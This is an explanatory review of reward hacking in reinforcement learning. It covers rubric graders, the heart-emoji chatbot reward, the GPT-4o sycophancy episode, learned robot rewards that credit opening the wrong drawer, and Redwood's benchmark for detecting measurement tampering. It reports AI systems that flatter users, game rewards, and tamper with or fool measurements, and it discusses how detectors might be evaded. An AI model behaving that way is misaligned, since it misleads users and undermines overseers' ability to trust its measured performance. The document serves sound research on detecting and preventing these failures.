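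Better grading solved only part of the problem. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong grader, judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the untrained model's for 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but longer, less relevant and less accurate.

A likely reason for the decline is construct underrepresentation. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to including something, and only 9% went to avoiding errors or other faults. It's easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. But the researchers didn't test whether changing these weights would prevent the decline, and they trained only one model in each condition. The judgements without the rubric also came from language models, which may have biases of their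 own.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied graders' biases by adding them deliberately. They added a bonus to the reward whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as particular words or praise for itself. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments, after 68 to 478 training steps. It generally did so sooner when the feature had been more common in good answers than in bad ones early in training. In the other two experiments, the feature may have been too rare for the policy to discover, as with the rare triggers that Egashira and colleagues studied.

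### Hearts and thumbs

When a user reacts to a chatbot's message, the software records the click almost without error, like a good sensor, but the click expresses the user's judgement. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a heart emoji.

Hearts were chosen partly because they were linked to continued use of the chatbot. A 10-percentage-point higher share of heart reactions on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up reactions. But people who already like a chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to return, so this link doesn't show that heart-attracting messages make people more satisfied.

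Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, and the researchers labelled all the others as negative examples. As with the missing step counts in HeartSteps, a negative label was ambiguous because the user may have disliked the message or may not have reacted to it.

Before training on the reward model, the researchers tested it on ten versions of the chatbot. Its average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts from real users. None of these versions had been trained to attract hearts, so the test did not cover behaviour that such training might produce. The researchers then trained new versions on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and tested them with real users.

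| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Messages containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 0.72% | (baseline) |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The 28% increase means about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The reward model had correctly predicted that hearts would increase, so the main fault was using hearts to measure satisfaction. People often give a heart to end a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to receive one. The versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the worst cases, the version with the highest weight said goodbye several times in a row to someone who was still typing.

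The reward model also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom respond to refusals with a heart. Removing unsafe examples from the training data hardly helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this bias.

OpenAI had a more serious failure with a similar signal. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, flattering users, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, its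 account can't show how much the thumbs-based reward contributed.

Annotators may have a similar bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe earlier research in which people comparing answers tended to prefer those that matched a user's views. Replacing users' reactions with annotators' choices may therefore not remove the incentive for sycophancy.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked good but did not measure sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, as the reward did, so they shared a weakness with it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

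## Sensor-based and learned rewards compared on the same task

A GPU timer and a chatbot's reward model are used for such different tasks that comparing them can't show which differences come from the type of reward. A few studies avoid this problem by changing only the reward and keeping the task, starting policy and training method the same. Their learned rewards are mostly *visual reward models*, which score a video of a robot against a written instruction, and language models that check answers. These models were trained mainly on progress labels and automatically generated comparisons, not on people's choices. The results therefore apply only partly to rewards learned from human preferences, because they include a fitted model's errors but not annotators' errors.

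### Two rewards for opening a drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the upper drawer had opened more than 20 millimetres further.

The sensor-based reward, *completion*, was how far the middle drawer was open at the end of the attempt, divided by 54 millimetres and capped at 1. The simulator gave the exact distance. The main learned reward came from Robometer, a visual reward model trained on more than a million videos of robots and people (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, *ROBOMETER*, 2026). Robometer receives eight frames of an attempt and the instruction "open the middle drawer", and the reward is its estimate of the probability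 that the robot has succeeded by the last frame. Luo and colleagues also tried RoboReward-8B, which scores an attempt from 1 to 5 (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, *ROBOREWARD*, 2026).

Every run started from the same policy, which had learned from demonstrations, and trained it for 5,040 practice attempts. Before this training, the policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and had wrong-drawer failures in 14.1%. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

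| Reward | Success | Wrong-drawer failures | Upper drawer opened further, whatever the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |

The 1.6-point increase under completion is well within the margin of error (3.6 points). Robometer produced 9.2 points more wrong-drawer failures than completion (±3.8), and a repetition with new training runs also found an increase. Judged by success rate alone, training on Robometer would have appeared to be working.

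In a second experiment, which started from a different policy, Luo and colleagues compared the same 2,560 test attempts before and after training on Robometer. Of the attempts that had failed without opening the wrong drawer, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures. Training mostly replaced attempts in which little happened with attempts in which a drawer opened, either the right or the wrong one.

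The comparison favours completion because its readings had no error, unlike a real sensor's, and because the researchers defined success by the same distance that completion measured. Completion also underrepresents what most cabinet owners would want, because a robot earns as much for opening both drawers as for opening only the middle one. This explains the 5.0 in the last column, because the robot opened both drawers in most of the extra cases. Completion still did better when success also required the upper drawer to stay roughly where it was. Over eight runs per reward, these successes rose by 10.8 points under completion and 4.8 under Robometer.

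### The same policies on a physical robot

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies, without further training, on a physical arm in front of a cabinet that matched the simulated one. For each reward, three policies made 40 attempts each, and the starting policy made 120.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
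| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |

The gap of 14.2 percentage points in wrong-drawer failures has a wide confidence interval, from about 4 to 25 points, but every policy trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer more often than any policy trained on completion. The Robometer policies each did so in 9 to 11 of 40 attempts, and the completion policies in 3 to 5. The difference in success is too small to favour either reward.

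In these trials, a habit learned in simulation carried over to a real cabinet. The trials don't show what effect training on real video would have had, although Robometer made the same error on real video. It gave the starting policy's physical attempts an average score of 0.10 overall, but wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59 and successes 0.34. There were only about a dozen successes, so it is uncertain whether wrong-drawer failures really score higher than successes, but both scored far above the overall average.

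### What an overall accuracy of 0.85 concealed

Before training, Robometer generally scored successes higher than failures, but it barely distinguished successes from wrong-drawer failures. Luo and colleagues tested it on the starting policy's simulated attempts using the usual measure, *AUROC*, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 against all failures and 0.539 against wrong-drawer failures alone.

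In the language of validity theory, which Luo and colleagues don't use, Robometer lacked discriminant validity. Its score separated opening a drawer from opening none, but barely separated opening one drawer from opening another. The overall figure hid this because it is a weighted average:

overall AUROC = λ × (AUROC against wrong-drawer failures) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC against other failures)

where λ is the share of all failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. The starting policy failed 424 times, 72 of them with the wrong drawer, so λ is 72 ÷ 424, or 0.17. The AUROC against the other 352 failures was 0.914. The overall figure is therefore

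0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85

Most failures were easy to recognise because the robot had achieved so little. If every wrong-drawer failure had outscored every success, the first term would have dropped to zero, but the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. The second experiment came close to this. Across all its attempts, before and after training, the overall AUROC was 0.813, but the AUROC for wrong-drawer failures was 0.372, so Robometer tended to score them above successes. Wrong-drawer failures made up 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts.

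Luo and colleagues located the fault by rescoring the same videos with different instructions, which resembles Campbell and Fiske's method of keeping the instrument and changing the trait. With the instruction "pick up the cup", Robometer's scores fell below 0.02, so it distinguished between kinds of task. With "open the top drawer", however, attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than those that opened the top one (0.60). RoboReward-8B showed the same error.

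Both models had trained on mismatched videos and instructions. Liang and colleagues paired videos of different tasks and trained Robometer to give no reward to the one that didn't match the instruction. Lee and colleagues kept a successful video and rewrote its instruction, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot might become an example of failing to put it on a shelf. These mismatches may be too easy to detect, since the wrong video often differs from the right one in several ways. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the same action on another object in the same scene.

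### Which outcomes become more common

A simple rule explains why successes and wrong-drawer failures rose together. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The best policy then multiplies the original probability of each attempt by e^(reward ÷ β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. When β is large, so that optimisation is weak, this gives approximately

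proportional growth of an outcome = (average reward for that outcome − average reward for all attempts) ÷ β

Robometer gave the starting policy's successes an average reward of 0.64, its wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all its attempts 0.32, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the other failures. Because successes and wrong-drawer failures both scored well above the overall average, training on this reward should make both more common and the other failures less common.

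If we set β to 0.5 and assume that all attempts with the same outcome have the same score, the multipliers are e^1.28 = 3.6 for successes, e^1.22 = 3.4 for wrong-drawer failures and e^0.36 = 1.4 for other failures.

| Outcome | Share before | Share × multiplier | Predicted share | Share after training on Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.62 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.48 | 23% | 25% |
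| Other failure | 69% | 0.98 | 47% | 48% |

The value of β is only illustrative, but the calculation shows that a bad outcome can become more common during training if it scores higher than the behaviour it replaces, even if it never scores higher than success. The starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in one attempt in seven, so this behaviour did not have to be discovered during training.

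When optimisation is stronger, the highest scores matter more than the averages. In a more restricted experiment, Luo and colleagues left the robot's controller unchanged and trained only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed random inputs for the controller. In two of the runs that used Robometer as the reward, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and from 14 to 53, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4. Selectors trained on completion reached 54 and 58 successes. The falling success rate would have revealed the problem in these runs, whereas the success rate in the main experiment concealed it.

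Learned rewards did not always have this effect. The restricted experiment consisted of 20 training runs on two tasks. Luo and colleagues tested some of the selectors under two conditions, for a total of 29 tests, and wrong-object failures clearly rose in 11 of them. Selectors trained on LIV, an older model that compares the final image with the instruction, showed no clear increase in wrong-drawer failures in any of six runs. On the drawer task under Robometer, the AUROC between successes and wrong-drawer failures barely predicted the size of the change (a correlation of 0.10). The gap between the average score of wrong-drawer failures and the overall average predicted it much better (0.80).

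### Predictions made before training

Luo and colleagues applied the rule to the second task, stacking. They fixed each prediction before the training runs that tested it, because a successful prediction is stronger evidence than an explanation fitted to known results. The robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube beside it. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations that stacked each cube half the time, and it usually chose a cube by its position instead of its colour. If it reached for the decoy's position more often, it would reach for the target's less often, so stacks of the decoy had to be compared with stacks of the target rather than with all attempts.

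Robometer tended to give higher scores when the stacked cube came from the second position, whichever cube it was. The rule therefore predicted scoring errors when a nearly red decoy stood there. When the decoy was blue, Robometer's score depended more on which cube was stacked than on its original position.

| Position of the target | Colour of the decoy | Prediction | Decoy stacks before and after training on Robometer |
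|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nearly red | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Nearly red | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| First | Nearly red or blue, in different attempts | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the first arrangement, training on the simulator's success signal eliminated decoy stacks, so the increase in them came from the reward, not the difficulty of the task. The third arrangement used the same reward and target position but included blue decoys. Robometer scored stacks of blue decoys so low that reaching for the decoy's position no longer increased the reward on average. Because the policy chose positions in much the same way for both colours, it also stopped stacking the nearly red decoys. More varied training conditions made the reward model's error harmless without any change to the model.

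Applying the rule takes some judgement because the researcher has to know which outcomes compete. In the second arrangement, decoy stacks scored about 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34, so the comparison used for the drawer would have wrongly predicted an increase. Comparing decoy stacks with target stacks, which averaged 0.73, gave the correct prediction. In the third arrangement, the policy chose a single position for both colours. Luo and colleagues had to account for this, because applying the rule to each colour separately would have given the wrong prediction for the nearly red decoy.

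The rule was right in all nine studies, including the drawer experiments and tests of a repair, and seven of those predictions came before training. This is a strong record, but it covers only two tasks, both with an obvious wrong object.

### Removing the wrong object's effect on the score

The rule also implies that a repair has to remove the credit an attempt earns by moving an object the instruction doesn't name. After each attempt in the simulator, Luo and colleagues put all such objects back in their original positions, rendered the eight frames again and gave them to the same Robometer model. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new frames showed that drawer as it was at the start, and the attempt looked like an ordinary failure.

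The starting policy's wrong-drawer failures now scored 0.19 on average, down from 0.61 and below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes kept almost their full score. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, almost the same changes as training on completion produced. On the physical robot, the trained policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

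Two controls support the explanation. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back still left 47 to 91 decoy stacks in 128 attempts. Withholding the reward whenever another object had moved more than a millimetre was too strict for the drawer task. The starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, and training with this rule reduced its successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts.

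Other remedies also failed. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction gave wrong-drawer failures higher scores than successes. Keeping the policy closer to its starting point only slowed the increase in wrong-drawer failures, because they rose along with success from the first checkpoint.

The successful repair needs no labels from people, but it needs the position of every object, so it still relies on the simulator for measurements even though a neural network gives the score. This makes the repair hard to use for training on a physical robot. It also prevents the learned reward from detecting changes to other objects, which completion cannot detect either. The share of attempts in which the upper drawer opened further was 4.7 percentage points higher than before training, because the frames no longer showed that the drawer had moved. A robot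 that knocked over a glass on its way to the drawer would lose no reward, since the new frames would show the glass standing.

### False successes and missing signals

Before Luo and colleagues found this kind of error in Robometer, Liang and colleagues had found it in a competing reward model, RoboReward. They trained a physical robot arm to move a bowl from a dish rack to a table, which its starting policy did in 20% of attempts. The reward model also determined when an attempt had succeeded and could end. During training, the smaller version of RoboReward classified 51 attempts as successes, but 45 of them had failed, often because the robot had picked up something other than the bowl. Robometer classified 18 as successes, all correctly. After 10,000 steps, the policy trained with Robometer succeeded in 85% of attempts and the one trained with RoboReward in 55%.

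Success more than doubled even with RoboReward, although nearly nine in ten of the successes it declared were false, so a rising success rate is weak evidence that a reward is sound. Robometer's 18 correct verdicts on one task also can't rule out errors on another. A bowl looks quite unlike most other objects on a table, whereas the drawers of a cabinet differ mainly in position. When Luo and colleagues applied Robometer's own success threshold to attempts on the drawer task, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed, compared with 73% of real successes.

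Lee and colleagues trained a physical robot on two tasks to compare learned rewards with a person's judgments. After each attempt, the reward came from a human observer, RoboReward-8B, or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics. The table gives success rates in 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
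| Human observer | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The order matches the two models' accuracy on a human-checked test set. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained on it. This is compatible with the finding that Robometer's overall AUROC did not reveal a serious fault. Lee and colleagues compared versions of a model at different stages of training, and better versions probably made fewer mistakes of every kind. They also judged the policies by success rate, which rose on the drawer task even as wrong-drawer failures became more common. Overall accuracy can therefore help to choose between a poor reward model and a good one, while revealing little about a particular error in the good one.

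Learned rewards can also be too strict. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a visual model to describe what had changed in a video since the previous moment and then estimate progress towards the goal. They used it as the only reward for robots learning 40 tasks from random behaviour. The robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks, compared with 7 when the general-purpose model GPT-5 supplied the reward and 5 when Gemini did.

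For each task, Schroeder and colleagues compared *perceived success*, the reward model's highest progress estimate, with true success, measured by the task's real reward. High perceived success with low true success indicates reward hacking. If both are low, the reward was probably too flat or noisy to learn from, which they call a *signal-limited* failure. Failures were mainly due to reward hacking when GPT-5 or Gemini was the reward model, and mainly signal-limited with SOLE-R1.

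A manual review of individual attempts supported this pattern. Reports of success that the video contradicted were the main error in 42% of GPT-5's failures and 38% of Gemini 3 Pro's, but only 9% of SOLE-R1's. In some of these cases, the gripper blocked the camera's view of an object and the model misclassified the object as lifted, much as in the earlier example where OpenAI's robot placed its hand in front of the camera. SOLE-R1 more often missed brief events, such as a latch opening (34% of its failures, compared with 14% of GPT-5's).

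The training data affected which kind of error dominated. When Schroeder and colleagues removed videos of realistic failures, keeping only expert demonstrations and partly reversed copies of them, reward hacking increased. Removing the written reasoning made weak signals more common. A developer can therefore shift a learned reward's errors in either direction. However, these experiments compared learned rewards only with one another and included no policy trained on the real reward.

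The starting policy also made a large difference. Robometer had helped an already trained robot reach 85% on the bowl task, but it produced almost no success on most of these 40 tasks, where the arm began by moving randomly. Such an arm may rarely do anything that Robometer scores above zero, or it may do things that were not in Robometer's training videos.

### Rules, judges and unit tests

Mathematics allows a similar comparison, because a fixed rule or a language model can check the same answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, measured each checker's *precision* (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and *recall* (the share of correct answers that are accepted). Rules that compared the final answer with a reference had a precision of at least 0.99, but an average recall of only 0.86 to 0.93. The correct answers they rejected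 were typically written in an equivalent form that the rules failed to match with the reference.

Suppose half of all answers are correct, and the rule has a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.86. It then accepts about 1% of wrong answers and rejects 14% of correct ones. Random errors at these rates would weaken the learning signal by about 15%. In practice the errors depend on format, so a policy can avoid many of them by writing answers in the form the rule accepts, without making the mathematics worse.

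Huang and colleagues trained a policy on the verdicts of a language model that wrote out its reasoning before judging. The reward and the policy's true accuracy diverged at around step 450, even though the model's ability to recognise equivalent forms of an answer ought to make it a better checker than the rules. A shorter training run might have made this judge look better than the rules. The divergence fits the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which accepting wrong answers did much more harm than rejecting correct ones.

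Programming is an exception to the pattern in which fixed code is too strict and learned models are too lenient. Gupta and Joshi found in their survey that unit tests, which are also fixed code, tend to accept wrong programs. The difference probably comes from how each reward handles cases its designer didn't foresee. A rule that looks for a match with a reference answer rejects anything unfamiliar, whereas a set of tests accepts every program that none of the tests catches. A GPU timer is like the tests, because any work it fails to cover makes the program look faster. The direction of the errors therefore depends more on how the reward handles unforeseen cases than on whether it comes from an instrument or a neural network.

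| | Sensor-based rewards | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of errors | Rules that match answers mostly reject correct ones. Unit tests and timers mostly give undeserved credit. | Most models give undeserved credit to results that resemble success. Training on realistic failures can make a model too strict instead. |
| Visibility | Anyone can read in the code what the reward measures, such as one drawer's opening. A false reading may still look normal. | The code doesn't reveal the error, and a high overall accuracy can hide it. Researchers have to score each kind of failure separately. |
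| Exploitability | It is highest when one trick works on every task, as with untimed GPU streams, and low when each task has a different gap. | It is highest when the base policy already produces a wrong result that outscores the behaviour it would replace. |
| Repair | Engineers can close a known gap by changing the code or adding an instrument, sometimes at a cost to honest behaviour. | Developers can retrain the model on closer failures or change its input. Re-rendering worked, but it required the position of every object. |

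## Checking a reward signal before and during training

Most of the faults described so far became apparent only after a policy had exploited them. A designer could have found some of them earlier. The tests in the table, which adapt the components of construct validity to rewards, suggest where to look. Researchers have mostly studied such tests separately, and often only to detect exploitation, not to reduce it.

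| Test | What it needs | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content: look for two behaviours that get the same correct reading but that the designer would judge differently | Knowledge of the goal | Parts of the goal that the reward leaves out | Omissions nobody thinks of, and false readings |
| Reliability: measure the same situation repeatedly | A situation that stays the same | Random error | Systematic error |
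| Convergent: measure the same attempts in another way | An instrument that works differently | False readings from one instrument | Errors that both instruments share |
| Discriminant: score near misses and irrelevant changes | Examples of each kind of failure | Credit for the wrong thing | Kinds of failure missing from the examples |
| Predictive: compare the reward with a later outcome | Time, and an outcome that plays no part in the reward | Rewards that rise without the goal | Behaviour that appears only after more training |
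| Adversarial: search for wrong behaviour that earns a high reward | A trusted way to recognise wrong behaviour | Exploits that no policy has learned yet | Exploits outside the search |
| Consequential: run a short training trial | A trusted measure kept out of training | Exploits that the policy actually learns | Exploits that need longer training or a more capable policy |

### A meter on a heat pump

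Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to control the heat pump in an office building. The heat pump has its own electricity meter, and the daily reward is the negative of the kilowatt-hours (kWh) the meter records that day. The construct is a comfortable building that wastes little energy.

The content test reveals the largest gap immediately, because a heat pump that stays off all winter earns the maximum reward. The designer puts a thermometer in the lobby and adds a penalty for temperatures below 20°C. The controller learns to heat the lobby and let the offices cool. The heat pump's daily use drops from 60 kWh to 35, but ten people bring in 1.5-kilowatt heaters and run them for five hours a day, using another 75 kWh. The reward improves by 25 even though the building now uses 110 kWh a day.

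The heat pump's meter is still accurate, so a reliability test would not detect a problem. A second meter on the same cable would give the same reading. The building's main meter would show the increase because it also measures electricity drawn from the sockets.

The designer could run a discriminant test by comparing electricity readings from mild and cold days under the same controller. The weather probably changes the reading more than the controller does. The controller can't exploit this, but a designer who compared January with March might credit the controller with savings that came from the weather. The hours that the reward covers matter more, because the controller can exploit them. If the reward counts only electricity used between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., the controller can earn reward by heating the building at 5 a.m.

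The next electricity bill and any complaints about the cold would serve as predictive tests. A trial on one floor, with desk thermometers that the reward doesn't use, would show sooner whether the controller had learned to leave the offices cold.

### When sensors agree

The designer might replace the lobby thermometer with three in the offices and give the reward only when all three read at least 20°C. If each thermometer wrongly reads at least 20°C 5% of the time when the offices are cold, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together one time in 8,000.

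This calculation fails if one action can change all three readings. Thermometers near the ceiling warm up together when the controller releases a short burst of hot air, while people at their desks stay cold. If the thermometers report through one server and the controller can write to it, one command can change every reading.

A formula from survey statistics converts instruments with correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent ones:

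effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of instruments and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.8, three thermometers are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

Language models used as judges lose independence in the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of questions and the best single judge on 71.8%. At this correlation, even an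 unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones (1 ÷ 0.39).

More accurate judges can be less independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten judges built from five small open models were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were equivalent to only 1.4, because the few mistakes they made were often the same. Combining six leading models with five small ones raised this effective number to 3.8, but their majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models (91.5% against 93.3%). The effective number measures how well errors average out, not how often the majority is right.

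Agreement also can't reveal an error that all the instruments share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for judges, and the same argument applies to thermometers. If three thermometers read 20°C, the room may be at 20°C, or it may be at 17°C with every reading three degrees too high. Because the readings are the same either way, only an outside measurement can distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab call this measurement an *anchor* and recommend using two of different kinds, because random error in a single anchor looks exactly like an error that all the judges share.

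They also derive an upper limit on how much a search can exploit these errors. Suppose each thermometer has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one degree, and the controller picks whichever of 100 settings gives the highest reading. On average, that reading overstates the temperature by at most 3.0 degrees with one thermometer. If the controller uses the average of three thermometers, the limit is 1.8 degrees when their errors are independent and 2.8 degrees when the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

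A low correlation measured under the old thermostat, like other evidence from the base policy, may not hold once the controller learns to use the burst of hot air.

Physics provides a check on the heat pump's electricity meter, much as the hardware speed limit does for a GPU timer. Suppose the building loses 180 kWh of heat on a cold day, and the heat pump delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity. Keeping the building at 20°C then takes about 60 kWh of electricity. If the meter reads 30 kWh and every thermometer reads 20°C, either something else is heating the building or an instrument is wrong. Sunshine could explain part of the difference, so the operator should inspect the system rather than penalize the agent automatically.

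Inspectors can also test a physical instrument directly. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (Li, Vavrek and Peisert, 2026) describes a test for radiation detectors used in nuclear treaty verification. The inspector runs an untampered detector through a random sequence of settings and records its responses, then repeats the sequence later and looks for changes. A similar test might reveal an altered electricity meter, but it would not detect heaters on another circuit.

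### Redwood Research's tampering benchmark

An attempt to fool several instruments may succeed with only some of them, and the resulting disagreement is evidence of tampering. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used this idea in an early benchmark, described in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). The benchmark has four sets of texts, and each text comes with several yes-or-no measurements of some outcome.

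In the *trusted* examples, the measurements are always right. These examples represent behaviour that people understand well, such as a policy's imitation of human demonstrations before reinforcement learning. In the *untrusted* examples, the measurements may be wrong, and the detector gets no labels showing where. Among examples in which every measurement is positive, the detector must separate *real positives*, where the outcome occurred, from *fake positives*, where it did not.

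| Dataset | Outcome and measurements | Example of a fake positive | Trusted examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Does a diamond remain in a simulated vault after a short program runs? Three checks cover shine, hardness and name. | The program removes the diamond, leaves a hard rock and changes the other two checks. | Programs built from simple templates | Four methods beat the simple baselines. |
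| Generated stories | Does an AI in a story reach its profit target? GPT-4 predicts the results of three audits. | The AI forges the bank's website and transaction records. | Simply written stories from a smaller range of prompts | The best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect. |
| Text properties | Did a text meet a condition that triggers three changes to it? Three questions check for the changes. | Other conditions triggered similar changes. | Texts with a separate set of conditions | The best method beat the baselines but fell well short of a detector trained on true labels. |
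| Function correctness | Is a program correct? The measurements are 5 to 10 tests. | A wrong program passes every test. | Programs of four lines or fewer | No method clearly beat the simplest baselines. |

The detectors start from a language model, which most of the methods first train to predict the measurements. *Probing for evidence of tampering*, the best method on the stories and the text properties, then trains a small classifier on the model's internal activity. The classifier learns to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree, in the hope that it will also recognise cases where tampering fooled every measurement. For the heat pump, the untrusted examples would be days when the office thermometers disagreed.

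The paper is inconsistent about its best results. Its discussion says the detectors on the diamond and story datasets almost matched ones trained on true labels, but its results section says that none came close on either dataset. The failure on function correctness matters more for rewards used in practice, because that dataset most resembles a real test harness. However, the language model was also poor at predicting the test results, and a wrong program that passes every test leaves no trace of a failed attempt at tampering.

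Roger and colleagues built the discrepancies into fixed datasets and did not train a policy against their detectors, so the benchmark measures only detection. A policy that lost reward whenever a detector flagged it might learn to tamper in ways that left no disagreement.

A later method needs less information. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes training several classifiers that all fit the trusted examples but confidently disagree on some new ones. One might learn "the diamond is there" and another "the checks are positive". A few true labels are then enough to choose between them. The method performed competitively on Redwood's benchmark without using the untrusted measurements.

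Such methods depend on the trusted examples being clean. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests this for image classifiers that contain a *backdoor*, a hidden pattern that triggers a wrong answer. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same pattern, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 and another's from 0.997 to 0.878. The detectors remained useful despite a few bad examples in this test, but nobody had trained a policy to evade them.

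### Searching for false positives before training

*Fuzzing* means testing software with many strange inputs. Ray (2026) applies it to verifiers in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*. Templates generate wrong answers, such as a text that mentions the right number and then gives a different one, or a program that prints the expected result instead of returning it. Ray gives each answer to the verifier under test and to a stricter one. A wrong answer that only the tested verifier accepts points to a bug.

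Ray deliberately wrote faulty verifiers for mathematics, for programs, and for the structured requests that a language model sends to other software. Repairing them one step at a time showed which checks mattered most.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted by the faulty verifier | Most effective repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83% | Requiring a marked final answer (from 83% to 23%) |
| Requests to other software | 87% | Checking the values as well as the field names (from 75% to 37%) |
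| Programs | 56% | Ignoring printed text (from 55% to 26%), then adding hidden tests (to 0%) |

After all the repairs, the verifiers accepted none of the wrong answers. The initial rates reflect bugs that Ray chose to include, so they don't estimate the rates for verifiers in use.

Ray also tested existing software. A checker called math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All 10 mentioned the right value without presenting it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on how strictly the designer defines an answer. A checker based on SymPy, a mathematics library, accepted none of the 60. Both checkers accepted all 40 correct answers, so the SymPy checker's strictness had no downside on these examples. Ray nevertheless presents it as a trade-off because the SymPy checker accepted fewer answers overall, 40 of 100 instead of 50. Another tool rejected all 80 faulty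 requests to other software, but only because it couldn't parse any of them.

To test whether an optimiser would exploit the bugs, Ray let a simple search algorithm choose answer templates that earned a high reward. With the faulty mathematics verifier, the average reward reached 0.97, but only 15% of answers were correct. With the strict verifier, the average reward was 0.76 and 76% of answers were correct. These two figures had to match because Ray also used the strict verifier to judge correctness, so the informative result is the rise in correct answers from 15% to 76%. Repairing the verifier reduced exploitation in this test, but the algorithm could only choose among prepared templates, which is much easier to control than training a language model.

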